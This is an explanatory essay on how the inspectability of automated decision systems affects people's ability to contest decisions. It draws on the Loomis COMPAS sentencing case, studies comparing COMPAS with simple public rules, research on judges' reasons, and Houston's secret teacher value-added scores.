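# Inspectable and opaque AI systems, and what each means for accountability in institutions

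## Why it matters whether a decision can be inspected

Banks, courts, schools, hospitals and welfare offices use computer systems to make decisions about people or to advise the officials who do. Some systems follow rules that programmers wrote by hand, some apply a statistical formula, and others use machine learning, in which software derives a rule from past cases. A system is inspectable if someone other than its operator can examine its rule, its inputs or its record of decisions, and opaque otherwise. A common argument in law and computer science is that accountability depends on inspectability, because people who cannot inspect a decision can only trust it, rather than challenge and correct it.

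*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes an automated system that refuses a woman a loan. The lender tells her that her credit history is insufficient and her debt is high for her income, which satisfies the duty to explain. To challenge the refusal, she would also need to check that the lender's data about her were accurate, test whether different figures would have changed the outcome, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. If the lender has put a stranger's debt on her file, the explanation will not reveal the error, because it gives no figure for her debt.

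Contestation means making a case that a decision was wrong to someone who has the power to change it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish it from recourse, which is advice on how to get a different answer next time, such as paying off a loan before applying again. Recourse assumes that the refusal was right, so it doesn't help an applicant who was refused because her file listed a stranger's debt. Computer scientists have written a lot about recourse but little about contestation. Freiesleben and colleagues blame this mainly on the lack of clear definitions, but they also note that institutions have little incentive to give people evidence that could be used against the institution.

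### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, gave what has become the standard account of opacity, which names three sources. A company or government may keep a system's workings secret. The workings may be open, but the reader may lack the skill to understand code or statistics. Or the system may be so complex that even a skilled reader with full access cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. For the third source, Burrell had in mind machine learning, where the rule may consist of a vast number of numerical weights that no person chose.

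The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert can read a system on behalf of someone who cannot, but neither helps much if the system is too complex. The provider, the organisation that makes the system, can avoid this complexity by choosing an interpretable model, which is simple enough in form for a person to follow. But if the provider keeps that model secret, a loan applicant still cannot inspect it.

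Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell and separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A large model is opaque in practice when a specialist might be competent to understand it but would never get through it, because it has too many connections or because its developers replace it within weeks. A system is opaque in principle when nobody, not even its developers, is in a position to understand it, for instance because no one can say what its layers mean. Wood and Rebera think virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways.

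Ordinary software can also be hard to understand. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that thousands of intersecting rules can exceed what any person can hold in mind, even though a person wrote each one. The paper also gives a reason to be careful with general claims about "AI". In its sample of highly cited papers on AI in government, 31% opened with the dangers or promise of one type of system and then studied another.

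### The argument in steps

The case for inspection runs as follows.

1. To contest a decision, a person must be able to point to an error in it.
2. To find an error, she needs the rule, the inputs or the record of how the decision came about.
3. With an opaque system she has none of these.
4. So she cannot contest a particular decision. She can only trust the system or reject it wholesale.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that no one recorded. Without that record, a loan applicant can still campaign against automated lending, but the campaign will not get her own application reviewed. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) adds that an organisation that must disclose how its system decides has a reason to find out for itself, even if nobody brings a challenge.

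The burden of proof need not lie on her, as the opening step assumes. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator should have to show that the decision was fair and lawful. Under such a rule, she could contest a refusal without first finding a fault in it, and an operator that couldn't explain its own system would presumably lose.

A more serious weakness is the claim that she needs the rule, the inputs or the record, because errors may show in outcomes alone. Stewart cites the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, which settled in 2023 for $365,000. According to Stewart, the agency could show from the pattern of rejections that the company's hiring software screened out applicants over 55. Stewart wants to make such evidence routine by giving people a right to rerun a system with altered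 inputs and see whether the answer changes, so that they can learn how it behaves without seeing inside it.

A person may also hold the decisive evidence herself. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "neglected overruling evidence" for facts that the decision-maker never considered and that would overturn the decision. A student flagged by a cheating detector might have dated drafts or a witness, and she can produce them without knowing anything about the detector. This helps less when the relevant facts are hard to prove. The loan applicant, for example, can hardly prove that she would have repaid. A figure for how uncertain the model was about her case might help her more. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) counts such a figure as useful material for a challenge, although the figure explains nothing about the model's internal logic.

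The argument is also incomplete, because an error that an applicant finds is not corrected until a body with the power to change the decision takes it up. Much depends, though, on the kind of error.

### Errors in one case and errors in the rule

The loan case fits Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions of error well. Write y = 1 if the applicant would repay and y = 0 if she would not. The ideal decision equals y, but the lender cannot observe y. Instead, it would use the probability p(x) that a person with her features x, such as income and debts, repays, and lend if p(x) is above a threshold τ. In practice, the lender has only an estimate p̂ of that probability, and the data on file, x̃, may differ from her true features. It lends if p̂(x̃) > τ.

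A loan refusal can be mistaken in several ways. The data on file may be false, the estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying may be inaccurate, or both may be accurate and the applicant would have repaid anyway. For example, a lender with a threshold of 0.8 refuses everyone whose chance of repaying is 0.7, even though seven in ten of them would have repaid. Inspecting the file or the model won't reveal this last kind of mistake, because nothing malfunctioned. Someone could still argue that the threshold is too strict, but that is an objection to the lender's policy.

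Many institutions rely on validation, which means measuring how often a system is right on cases with known outcomes, without looking inside it. Suppose validation shows that the lender's system is right 95% of the time. If new applicants resemble the old ones, about 50 of the next 1,000 decisions will be wrong, and the lender can't tell which ones from that figure.

Systems with the same overall accuracy can differ widely in how likely their refusals are to be wrong. Suppose a lender decides 1,000 loan applications with 95% accuracy, making 50 errors, and refuses 100 applicants. If 40 of the errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, 40% of those refused have a valid complaint. If only 10 are, the share falls to 10%. The lender will seldom learn which is the case, because people who are refused a loan have no chance to repay it.

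The applicant has to look at her own case to find out whether she is one of the 50. If her file contains a wrong figure, that may well settle the matter, but the file will not show that the rule treats a whole group badly. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-written rule that declines benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule is easy to read and mentions neither sex nor children, yet it may discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave.

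In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 claimants have been on maternity leave, and they receive 25 of the 50 wrong decisions. Their error rate is 25%, while the rate for the other 900 is under 3%. Each of the 25 women could read her whole file and find the right dates and a correct application of the rule. Only someone who compares all 1,000 cases will see the pattern.

A wrong figure in one file and a bad rule need different repairs. A clerk can correct the figure without changing anyone else's case. A bad rule keeps producing bad decisions until someone rewrites it, even after one claimant has won her appeal.

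### What there is to inspect

An outsider can ask to see the rule, the record of a single decision, and the aggregate results. Reading the rule can reveal that it uses a factor the law forbids or departs from the policy it should carry out. It can't reveal that a clerk typed a wrong figure, but the record of the decision, meaning whatever a person or machine wrote down about it, can. Aggregate results can reveal error rates that differ between groups, provided that someone has kept the outcomes and knows which group each person belongs to.

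Access to a system's rule, its inputs or its record of decisions does not bring access to the other two. A lender could publish its formula but keep no record of the data that went into it, or run a model that nobody can follow but keep a perfect record of every applicant's inputs and score. People subject to an opaque system therefore lack all three only when the system is among the most closed. Secrecy can block access to all three, while complexity hides only the rule and leaves the inputs and aggregate results as readable as before.

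When a model's rules are too complex to read, engineers offer post-hoc explanations instead. A separate method produces these accounts of the model's output afterwards, and they may or may not match what the model did. Freiesleben and colleagues examined several common methods and found that they provide weak grounds for challenging a decision. Suppose one of them indicates that the applicant would have had a better chance of approval if she had asked for a larger loan. That defies common sense and suggests that the model's estimates are inaccurate for some cases near hers, but it doesn't establish that refusing her was wrong.

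They argue that, by the lender's own standards, better grounds for reversal would be a false input, overruling evidence like the student's, or disagreement about her among equally well-supported models. Usually only the lender can produce evidence of such disagreement, because it holds the training data.

How much a record helps depends on what it contains. Brandes's standard is that a reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it may be relied on for, work through it again or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. Brandes applied this standard to 25 statements of reasons from 25 online platforms, which EU law requires to justify their restrictions on content and accounts. In 18 of the statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule the platform invoked. The count is rough because a language model did the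 coding and Brandes checked it.

A full record may also be false, and checking the record alone will not reveal this. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who falsified records or adjusted their timing.

Institutions kept records for different purposes long before they had software. Clinical notes let the next doctor or nurse continue the treatment. Automatic, time-stamped logs, such as those made by a flight recorder, let investigators reconstruct a sequence of events. A judge's written reasons, unlike the other two, are mainly for readers who may disagree. They let the losing side and a higher court test the grounds of the decision.

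The timing of an explanation also matters. Brandes recounts that US courts hold a government agency to the grounds it gave when it acted, and distrust reasons it offers later. A post-hoc explanation of a model's output deserves some of the same distrust.

Few applicants could examine a model or a table of outcomes themselves, so someone may have to do it for them. Auditability is the set of features, in a system and in its operator's practices, that let an independent party check the system, such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability. They argue that an auditor can assess a system against a standard even if it is neither transparent nor explainable, although both help. They have less confidence in audits that organisations run on themselves, because outsiders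 rarely see the results.

### Who can act on an error

An auditor who finds a fault may still have nobody to report it to. The most widely used definition of accountability, from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), covers this problem. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

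Bovens says that transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular forum will scrutinise it. He says accountability also requires the possibility of consequences, which distinguishes it from merely supplying information. The forum need not impose these consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot enforce a finding and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

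By this test the lender has not yet accounted to anyone. It has given the applicant information, but she cannot question it or use it to bring about any consequences. It may also be unclear who should answer her. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to establish who did what. Automating a decision adds at least one more contributor. The provider built the model, while the deployer, the organisation that uses it to decide, may have entered the data and chosen the threshold. If the record does not separate their contributions, each can blame the other.

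A working procedure for contesting decisions needs more than an explanation. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* uses a list from earlier work: the person must get notice of the decision, notice that she can contest it, an explanation, and a way to lodge a challenge, which must then trigger a review. Stewart describes how the procedure can fail. People may get an explanation but no evidence, or evidence but no forum. The forum may have no standard to decide by. Or people may win and see nothing change, as when a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record.

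Stewart tried to measure how much evidence matters, using 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved disputes in which they had at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 in which they had none. Success could mean a settlement of $50,000 or more.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Stewart coded every case alone and says that selection almost certainly accounts for the association, since the disputes that reach a court are not typical. Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim about the system, and such people would be more likely to win anyway. The six disputes with online platforms may be more telling. The challengers had full access to the evidence in all six and lost every one, because a US statute known as Section 230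 shields platforms from liability.

To judge whether inspection helped anyone, one has to know what the institution recorded, who could read it, who contested the decision, and what the institution corrected and how soon. Speed matters because an applicant whose loan arrives after the house has been sold to someone else still can't buy it.

One person's successful challenge may still leave a faulty rule in place. To address this, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the resulting changes to the rule, in addition to a second review by an impartial forum that must respond to substantial points. A reader of the register could notice, for example, that two dozen women had each appealed over the same six months of leave.

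## A prison sentence and a secret risk score

Courts made decisions contestable long before computers. A judge hears both sides in public, a court reporter takes down what they say, and the judge gives reasons for the result. The losing side can appeal, but it must point to a mistake, such as a finding the evidence doesn't support or a law the judge misread. The higher court publishes its reasons, which become precedent that lower courts must follow in similar cases.

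In Wisconsin, a judge has wide discretion over a sentence but must explain it. Higher courts there treat it as an error to impose a sentence without "an explained judicial reasoning process", or to rely on facts missing from the record or on an improper factor such as race. The offender has to prove that reliance by clear and convincing evidence, which would be very hard if judges never said what they had considered.

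Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, point out that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any. Even a judge who explains a sentence in full may have relied on something that nobody in the courtroom understands. Eric Loomis made that complaint in an appeal that led to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the best-known US ruling on a secret risk score.

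### The score in Loomis's file

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the shooting charges but had them "read in", which meant the judge could still consider them at sentencing. The judge then ordered a background report on Loomis, which included a COMPAS risk assessment.

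COMPAS is scoring software that the company Northpointe (now Equivant) sells to courts and prisons. It uses a person's criminal file and their answers in an interview. The full questionnaire has 137 items, and according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* one item covers whether the person's parents have ever been to jail or prison. The software gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of pretrial misconduct, any new offence and a violent new offence. A score of 8 or more counts as high, and Loomis scored high on all three.

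COMPAS isn't machine learning, though people often discuss it as an example of AI. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) notes that experts designed its formula by hand. Northpointe's documentation suggests that a person could follow the formula if the company released it, so COMPAS is opaque because of secrecy rather than complexity.

The background report included a warning against using risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how harsh a sentence to give. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis received two consecutive terms totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

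He then asked for a new sentencing hearing. He had a transcript of what the judge had said, his three scores, and a list of 21 questions about his past with the answers entered into the software. He could check the list's figure of 12 earlier arrests, for example, but he couldn't find out how much an arrest counted or how the software turned the answers into a score, because Northpointe treated this as a trade secret.

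The judge knew no more than Loomis did about how the software calculated the score. David Thompson, a defence expert, testified that the court didn't even know whether the software had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

### Why he lost

Loomis argued that the sentence violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had based a death sentence partly on a report the defence never saw. The US Supreme Court held that nobody should be sentenced to death on the basis of information he had no chance to deny or explain. Loomis said a score with a secret formula put him in the same position.

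The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the comparison, and no justice dissented. Loomis had seen the same document as the judge. He could check the 21 answers and argue from other facts that the scores were wrong.

But a person who finds a wrong answer also has to show that it mattered. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who noticed only afterwards that his COMPAS form contained an error. According to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. He would have needed the formula, which he didn't have, as well as the input.

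Loomis also claimed a right to be sentenced as an individual rather than as a member of a group. The justices agreed that a score can identify a high-risk group but not a high-risk person, and said that letting a score decide a sentence might violate due process. They found that the score hadn't decided Loomis's sentence. At a later hearing the trial judge had said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score.

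The judge's statement deserves the same caution as a government agency's after-the-fact reasons, since he made it only after Loomis had challenged the sentence. The justices checked it against the sentencing transcript, in which the judge also discussed the crime and Loomis's record. But he gave the risk assessment as one of his reasons for refusing probation, and nobody can rerun the hearing without it to see whether the sentence would have been the same.

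Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS takes account of sex. He thought the software treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its version. The justices allowed the use of sex either way, reasoning that a tool that ignored it would misjudge both men and women.

They did restrict how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also name other factors that support the sentence independently. Any background report with a COMPAS assessment has to include these limits, along with a written warning that

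- Northpointe has invoked its trade secret to withhold how the software weighs factors and calculates scores,
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and not particular individuals,
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk,
- the software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on people in Wisconsin,
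- its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These warnings are meant to make judges careful, but they don't help anyone find a mistake. A judge who reads that some studies have raised questions still can't tell whether a score of 8 should be a 5. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to set out on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any risk tool they considered. She also said that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the subject.

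In the same case, the trial judge did correct one error within a single hearing. He had misstated the law on how to treat dismissed charges and charges that were read in, but he took a break, read the published precedent, and continued under the right rule. Anyone in the room could have looked up that rule. If COMPAS had contained an equally serious mistake, neither the judge nor Loomis would have had a source to check. Loomis's sentence stood, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017.

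### Testing the secret formula against public ones

The case for keeping COMPAS secret would be stronger if its formula predicted better than any method a court could publish. Several research groups have tested whether it does, mostly using Broward County, Florida, records that the news organisation ProPublica obtained and released in 2016. The records include people's COMPAS scores and show whether the police arrested them again within two years.

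*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people who had no training. The researchers recruited 400 participants online and gave each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, including facts such as age, sex, current charge and number of earlier offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right. On average they were right 62% of the time. When the researchers pooled the answers for each of the 1,000 defendants, accuracy rose to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, but the difference was not statistically significant. Since 48% of these defendants were arrested again, someone who predicted "no" every time would have been right 52% of the time.

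The researchers also fitted logistic regressions, a standard statistical method that gives each factor a weight and converts the total into a probability. A regression on the same seven facts did as well as COMPAS, and one that used only age and the number of previous convictions did nearly as well.

Another group wanted a rule that a judge could read in a few seconds. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program called CORELS that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. On the Broward data it produced this one:

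- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

To choose a list, CORELS minimises

(share of past cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ sets the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every list would take too long, so the program drops a partial list as soon as it can prove that no completion of it would beat the best list found so far. When the search ends, the program has shown that no other list made from the same conditions scores better on the training data. This guarantee doesn't cover new cases, so the researchers split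 the data into ten parts and repeatedly tested the method on a part it hadn't trained on.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result. They then made the task more realistic, and participants did worse than COMPAS. When only 11% of defendants went on to be arrested for a violent crime, participants who got no feedback were right 60% of the time and COMPAS 89%. But someone who predicted no arrest for every defendant would have been just as accurate as COMPAS.

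A better test is whether a method can rank people correctly by risk. In a set of offenders from a southwestern state, the half that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. The half that the LSI-R, an established risk tool, scored as riskiest contained 74%. Scientific American reported that researchers behind the earlier study contested Lin and colleagues' results.

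If Lin and colleagues are right, courts have good reason to prefer a statistical tool to a judge's unaided guess. But their results don't favour a secret tool over a public one. They fitted their own logistic regression to the facts the participants saw. In the southwestern data, the half of people it ranked riskiest included 80% of those who returned to prison, a larger share than in the half the LSI-R ranked riskiest. The regression's accuracy on the Broward data appears below.

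| Alternative to COMPAS | Accuracy of the alternative | Accuracy of COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people, answers pooled (Dressel and Farid) | 67% | 65.2% |
| Regression on seven facts (Dressel and Farid) | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Three rules and a default (Angelino and colleagues) | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Regression, any new arrest (Lin and colleagues) | 68% | 65% |
| Regression, arrest for violence (Lin and colleagues) | 89% | 89% |

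All five rows come from one Florida county, and arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they depend on where the police look. Within those limits, no one has been able to measure any gain in accuracy from secrecy. Whether simple models are also as accurate as complex ones on richer data, such as medical records, is a separate dispute.

The public rule might not have helped Loomis get a shorter sentence. His report listed 12 earlier arrests, and if these count as more than three prior offences, the rule predicts a new arrest whatever his age. But he would have known the reason for the prediction, and he could have told the judge that the rule came from Florida, that it predicts arrest for any crime, not specifically for a violent one, and that it is wrong about a third of the time.

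A readable rule's weak points are also easy to see. This rule predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested, including those with no record, and a defence lawyer could object to that in a few words.

### What secrecy hides

Shorter rules also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong and the mistakes are independent, a form with 137 answers has about a 75% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁷) of containing at least one mistake. For a rule that needs only age, sex and prior offences, the chance is about 3%. Each mistake in the short rule is more likely to change the result, but it is also much easier to find. Most mistakes on the long form may barely change the score, and outsiders can't tell which ones change it more.

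Publishing a formula doesn't prevent this kind of error. Rudin and colleagues mention a case in California where someone entered far too short a criminal history into a simple scoring system. A court released the defendant, and he murdered a bystander before his trial.

The same researchers tried to work out part of the COMPAS formula from outside. Northpointe's guide gives the general shape of the formula for violence but not the weights w:

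score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

By this formula, the lowest score at any given age should belong to someone with no other risk factors whose first arrest is the current one. That person's current age and age at first arrest are the same, so the lowest scores should fall in a straight line as age rises. In the Broward data they follow a curve, dropping by about 0.2 for each year of age up to 22, by 0.07 a year from then until 35, and more slowly after that. Either the guide is wrong or the software doesn't work as described, and only Northpointe could say which.

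The most serious charge against COMPAS came from ProPublica, which reported that the software wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones. ProPublica also used a regression to argue that race made a difference even after allowing for age and criminal record, but the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33, so if the effect of age is a curve, the effect of youth could appear in the regression as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues think that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, after allowing for age and criminal record, but they admit that they can't verify this.

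An open rule makes such an argument easier to settle. Rudin and colleagues tested the simplest rule they could think of, which predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. It wrongly flagged Black defendants about ten percentage points more often than white defendants. Everyone can see where that gap comes from and can argue about whether a court should punish people for being young. With COMPAS, researchers have instead spent years arguing about what the formula contains.

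### Who may see the formula

Northpointe has a commercial argument for secrecy that doesn't depend on accuracy. Companies invest in products because they can stop others from copying them, and COMPAS took years of research. Rudin and colleagues accept this reasoning in general but think secrecy is unnecessary here, since academics have built equally good models and given them away. A state could also pay a developer a lump sum and publish the model.

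Some defenders of secret models add that people would game a public formula. This argument seems weak for a rule built on age and past convictions, which a defendant can't change. It is stronger for questions about friends or drug use, where a defendant who knew the weights could slant his answers to lower his score.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Either rule would have shifted the burden from Loomis to Northpointe, which would have had to show that its secret formula was worth having.

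US law on access to risk tools varies by state. When the Wisconsin court ruled, Kentucky already required judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, and Washington required it where one was available. Neither requirement gives a defendant the right to see how the tool works.

Idaho went further in 2019 with a statute on pretrial risk tools. It makes public the documents and data a developer used to build or validate a tool, and gives defendants the right to see the calculations behind their own scores. Developers can't withhold this information as a trade secret. Loomis and Rodríguez lacked this access, but the statute covers only decisions made before trial, so it wouldn't apply to a score used at sentencing or parole.

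### Judges are opaque too

A defender of COMPAS can reply that judges are no easier to inspect, since nobody can see how much weight a judge gives each factor. Rudin and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of COMPAS, concede this. They call judges' thinking a black box that produces inconsistent and error-prone decisions, and say that abolishing COMPAS without an open replacement would leave courts relying on that black box instead.

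In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argued that critics hold software to a double standard by asking for a view of its inner workings that no human decision-maker provides. A year earlier the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that software can even make discrimination easier to detect. An investigator can change one fact about a defendant, run the program again and compare the results, which is impossible with a judge who has already seen the case.

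Judges publish reasons for their decisions, but those reasons may not be what moved them. Experiments with serving judges in China support this. Chinese law forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most judges had said that precedent played at most a marginal part in their decisions. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) gave judges a realistic case to decide, along with statutes and earlier decisions. The judges usually opened the earlier decisions first and spent more time on them than on the statutes. The earlier decisions seem to have influenced their judgments, though the judges rarely mentioned them in their reasons.

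That omission might be harmless, since the law told the judges not to cite what they left out. But Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that legally irrelevant facts could sway judges, who then used a range of legal techniques to justify their decisions. A reader of those judgments would find proper legal arguments and no trace of the bias.

A written reason can therefore be as unfaithful as a post-hoc explanation of a model, but it still has an effect. Once a judge has given a ground, the sentence depends on it. If the ground is unlawful or the facts don't support it, a higher court can send the case back, whatever the judge was really thinking. Because other lawyers will quote the ground in later cases, a judge who invents one to suit a single defendant may be held to it when the next defendant is more sympathetic.

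An earlier Wisconsin sentencing case illustrates this. The defendant, Harris, appealed because the trial judge had criticised him for being unemployed while his child's mother worked. He said the judge had punished him for being a stay-at-home father. The higher court reviewed the record, found that he hadn't been the child's main carer, and upheld the sentence. It could answer his complaint because the judge had made the remarks aloud and a court reporter had taken them down.

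The duty to give reasons is valuable because it rules out sentences that have no lawful ground, but a biased judge's sentence will usually be upheld on appeal if the judge can find a lawful ground that fits the facts. The duty can't catch a judge who is slightly harsher to every defendant of one race. Someone has to compare many sentences to find that bias, as with a faulty rule in software. The restrictions in *Loomis* have the same weakness. A judge who refused probation only because of the score could still list the crime and the criminal record as independent grounds, and no appeal court would know.

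Kleinberg's point about software, however, applies only if investigators have access to the software. They can't run COMPAS again with one fact changed unless Northpointe lets them. So a secret score lacks the main advantage a program has over a judge, and it doesn't come with reasons either.

### Does writing reasons change the decision?

Having to give reasons might also improve the decision itself, by making the judge think. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this on serving judges in China. In the first experiment, some judges saw material designed to make them dislike the defendant. The material affected those who had to write down their reasons before deciding significantly less than those who decided straight away.

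Liu's second experiment replaced the writing with a compulsory pause for thought, which had a similar effect. So the benefit may come from slowing down rather than from writing itself. In the third, the judges handed the writing to someone else, much as many judges let a law clerk draft their opinions, and this made the bias stronger.

These results are compatible with the evidence on rationalisation. Judges who write first have to look for reasons while the outcome is still open, but judges who decide first, or who tell a clerk what to argue for, only have to defend a choice they have already made. A court that wants the benefit of written reasons should therefore have judges write them before deciding, and should be wary of letting software write them if delegating to a program works at all like delegating to a clerk. Liu's experiments didn't test whether it does, and they measured how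 far judges resisted one planted bias, not whether their decisions were correct.

### When an explanation discourages an appeal

Reasons also affect the people who receive them. In 2026 researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and the rest got no explanation.

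UCD Smurfit School's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, presents the results as encouraging. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who had read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who had read how it reached its recommendation.

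A court with a long waiting list may welcome fewer appeals, but they are good for the losing party only if the ruling was right. Suppose that 100 people lose their cases and 10 of those rulings are wrong. If 60% of them appeal, whether or not the ruling was right, higher courts review six of the ten mistakes. If an explanation makes people feel better about losing and lowers the rate to 50% for right and wrong rulings alike, higher courts review five, and one more person is left with a wrong ruling.

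A useful explanation would lead the 90 people with a sound ruling to appeal less often, and the ten with a mistaken ruling to appeal more often, because they could see what had gone wrong. The Dublin figures don't distinguish between sound and mistaken rulings, so they can't show whether this happened.

It may not have, since in the study a feeling of being respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. A court can show respect just as well while explaining a ruling that is wrong. A better experiment would plant an error in some of the rulings, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else, and count how many participants notice it and appeal. The participants were also only imagining a loss, and someone facing six years in prison might read the explanation more closely.

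## Two school scoring systems, one secret and one published

Loomis lost partly because the court found that the secret score hadn't decided his sentence. Teachers in Houston, Texas, did better in court against a secret score that their employer had made an official ground for dismissal. In England in 2020, the exams regulator published the whole formula behind a set of disputed grades, and officials dropped the grades four days later. The Houston and English systems both used ordinary statistics, not AI. The English dates make it hard to prove that publishing a faulty system brings it down while secrecy protects it, although the two cases together seem to show this.

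### How Houston scored its teachers

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston school district rated teachers partly on how much their pupils' test results improved. This measure counted for half of a teacher's appraisal until 2014 and for 30% in 2014–15, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The software company SAS calculated the scores with a statistical model called EVAAS. Roughly, the model compares the average improvement of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. The difference is the teacher's "value-added" score.

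Test results vary by chance, so each score comes with a standard error, which measures how far chance alone might have moved it. The district used the ratio of the two:

index = value-added score ÷ standard error.

The index put each teacher in one of five bands.

| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
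| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Under −2 | Well below |

Suppose a teacher has a score of −4.2 with a standard error of 2.0. Her index is −2.1, so her rating is "well below". She finds that the file lists as hers a pupil she never taught. Without that pupil, her score would be −3.8 and, if the standard error stayed the same, her index would be −1.9, so her rating would be only "below".

She could lose her job because of that one record. The district classed teachers who scored −2.00 or lower as ineffective and in 2012 set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of them. It also added low value-added scores to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract. Over the next few years it fell well short of the goal, but 20% to 25% of the teachers it classed as ineffective left each year.

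Some teachers with an index under −2 may have been unlucky. If chance errors follow a bell curve, about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers will score that low. Checking the arithmetic would not identify them, because the arithmetic is right. The teachers' lawsuit was mostly about the simpler problem that nobody could check the arithmetic.

### What nobody in Houston could check

A teacher received her score, a general description of the method, and a list of the pupils linked to her, with the share of each pupil's teaching that the district credited to her. She could find a wrong name on that list, but she couldn't see how it affected her score. SAS treated its equations and software as trade secrets and wouldn't show them to the teachers or even to the district. The district admitted that it neither verified the scores itself nor had hired anyone else to verify them.

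It also conceded that no teacher could reproduce her own score. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores either, even though he had much more access to the code than a teacher would get.

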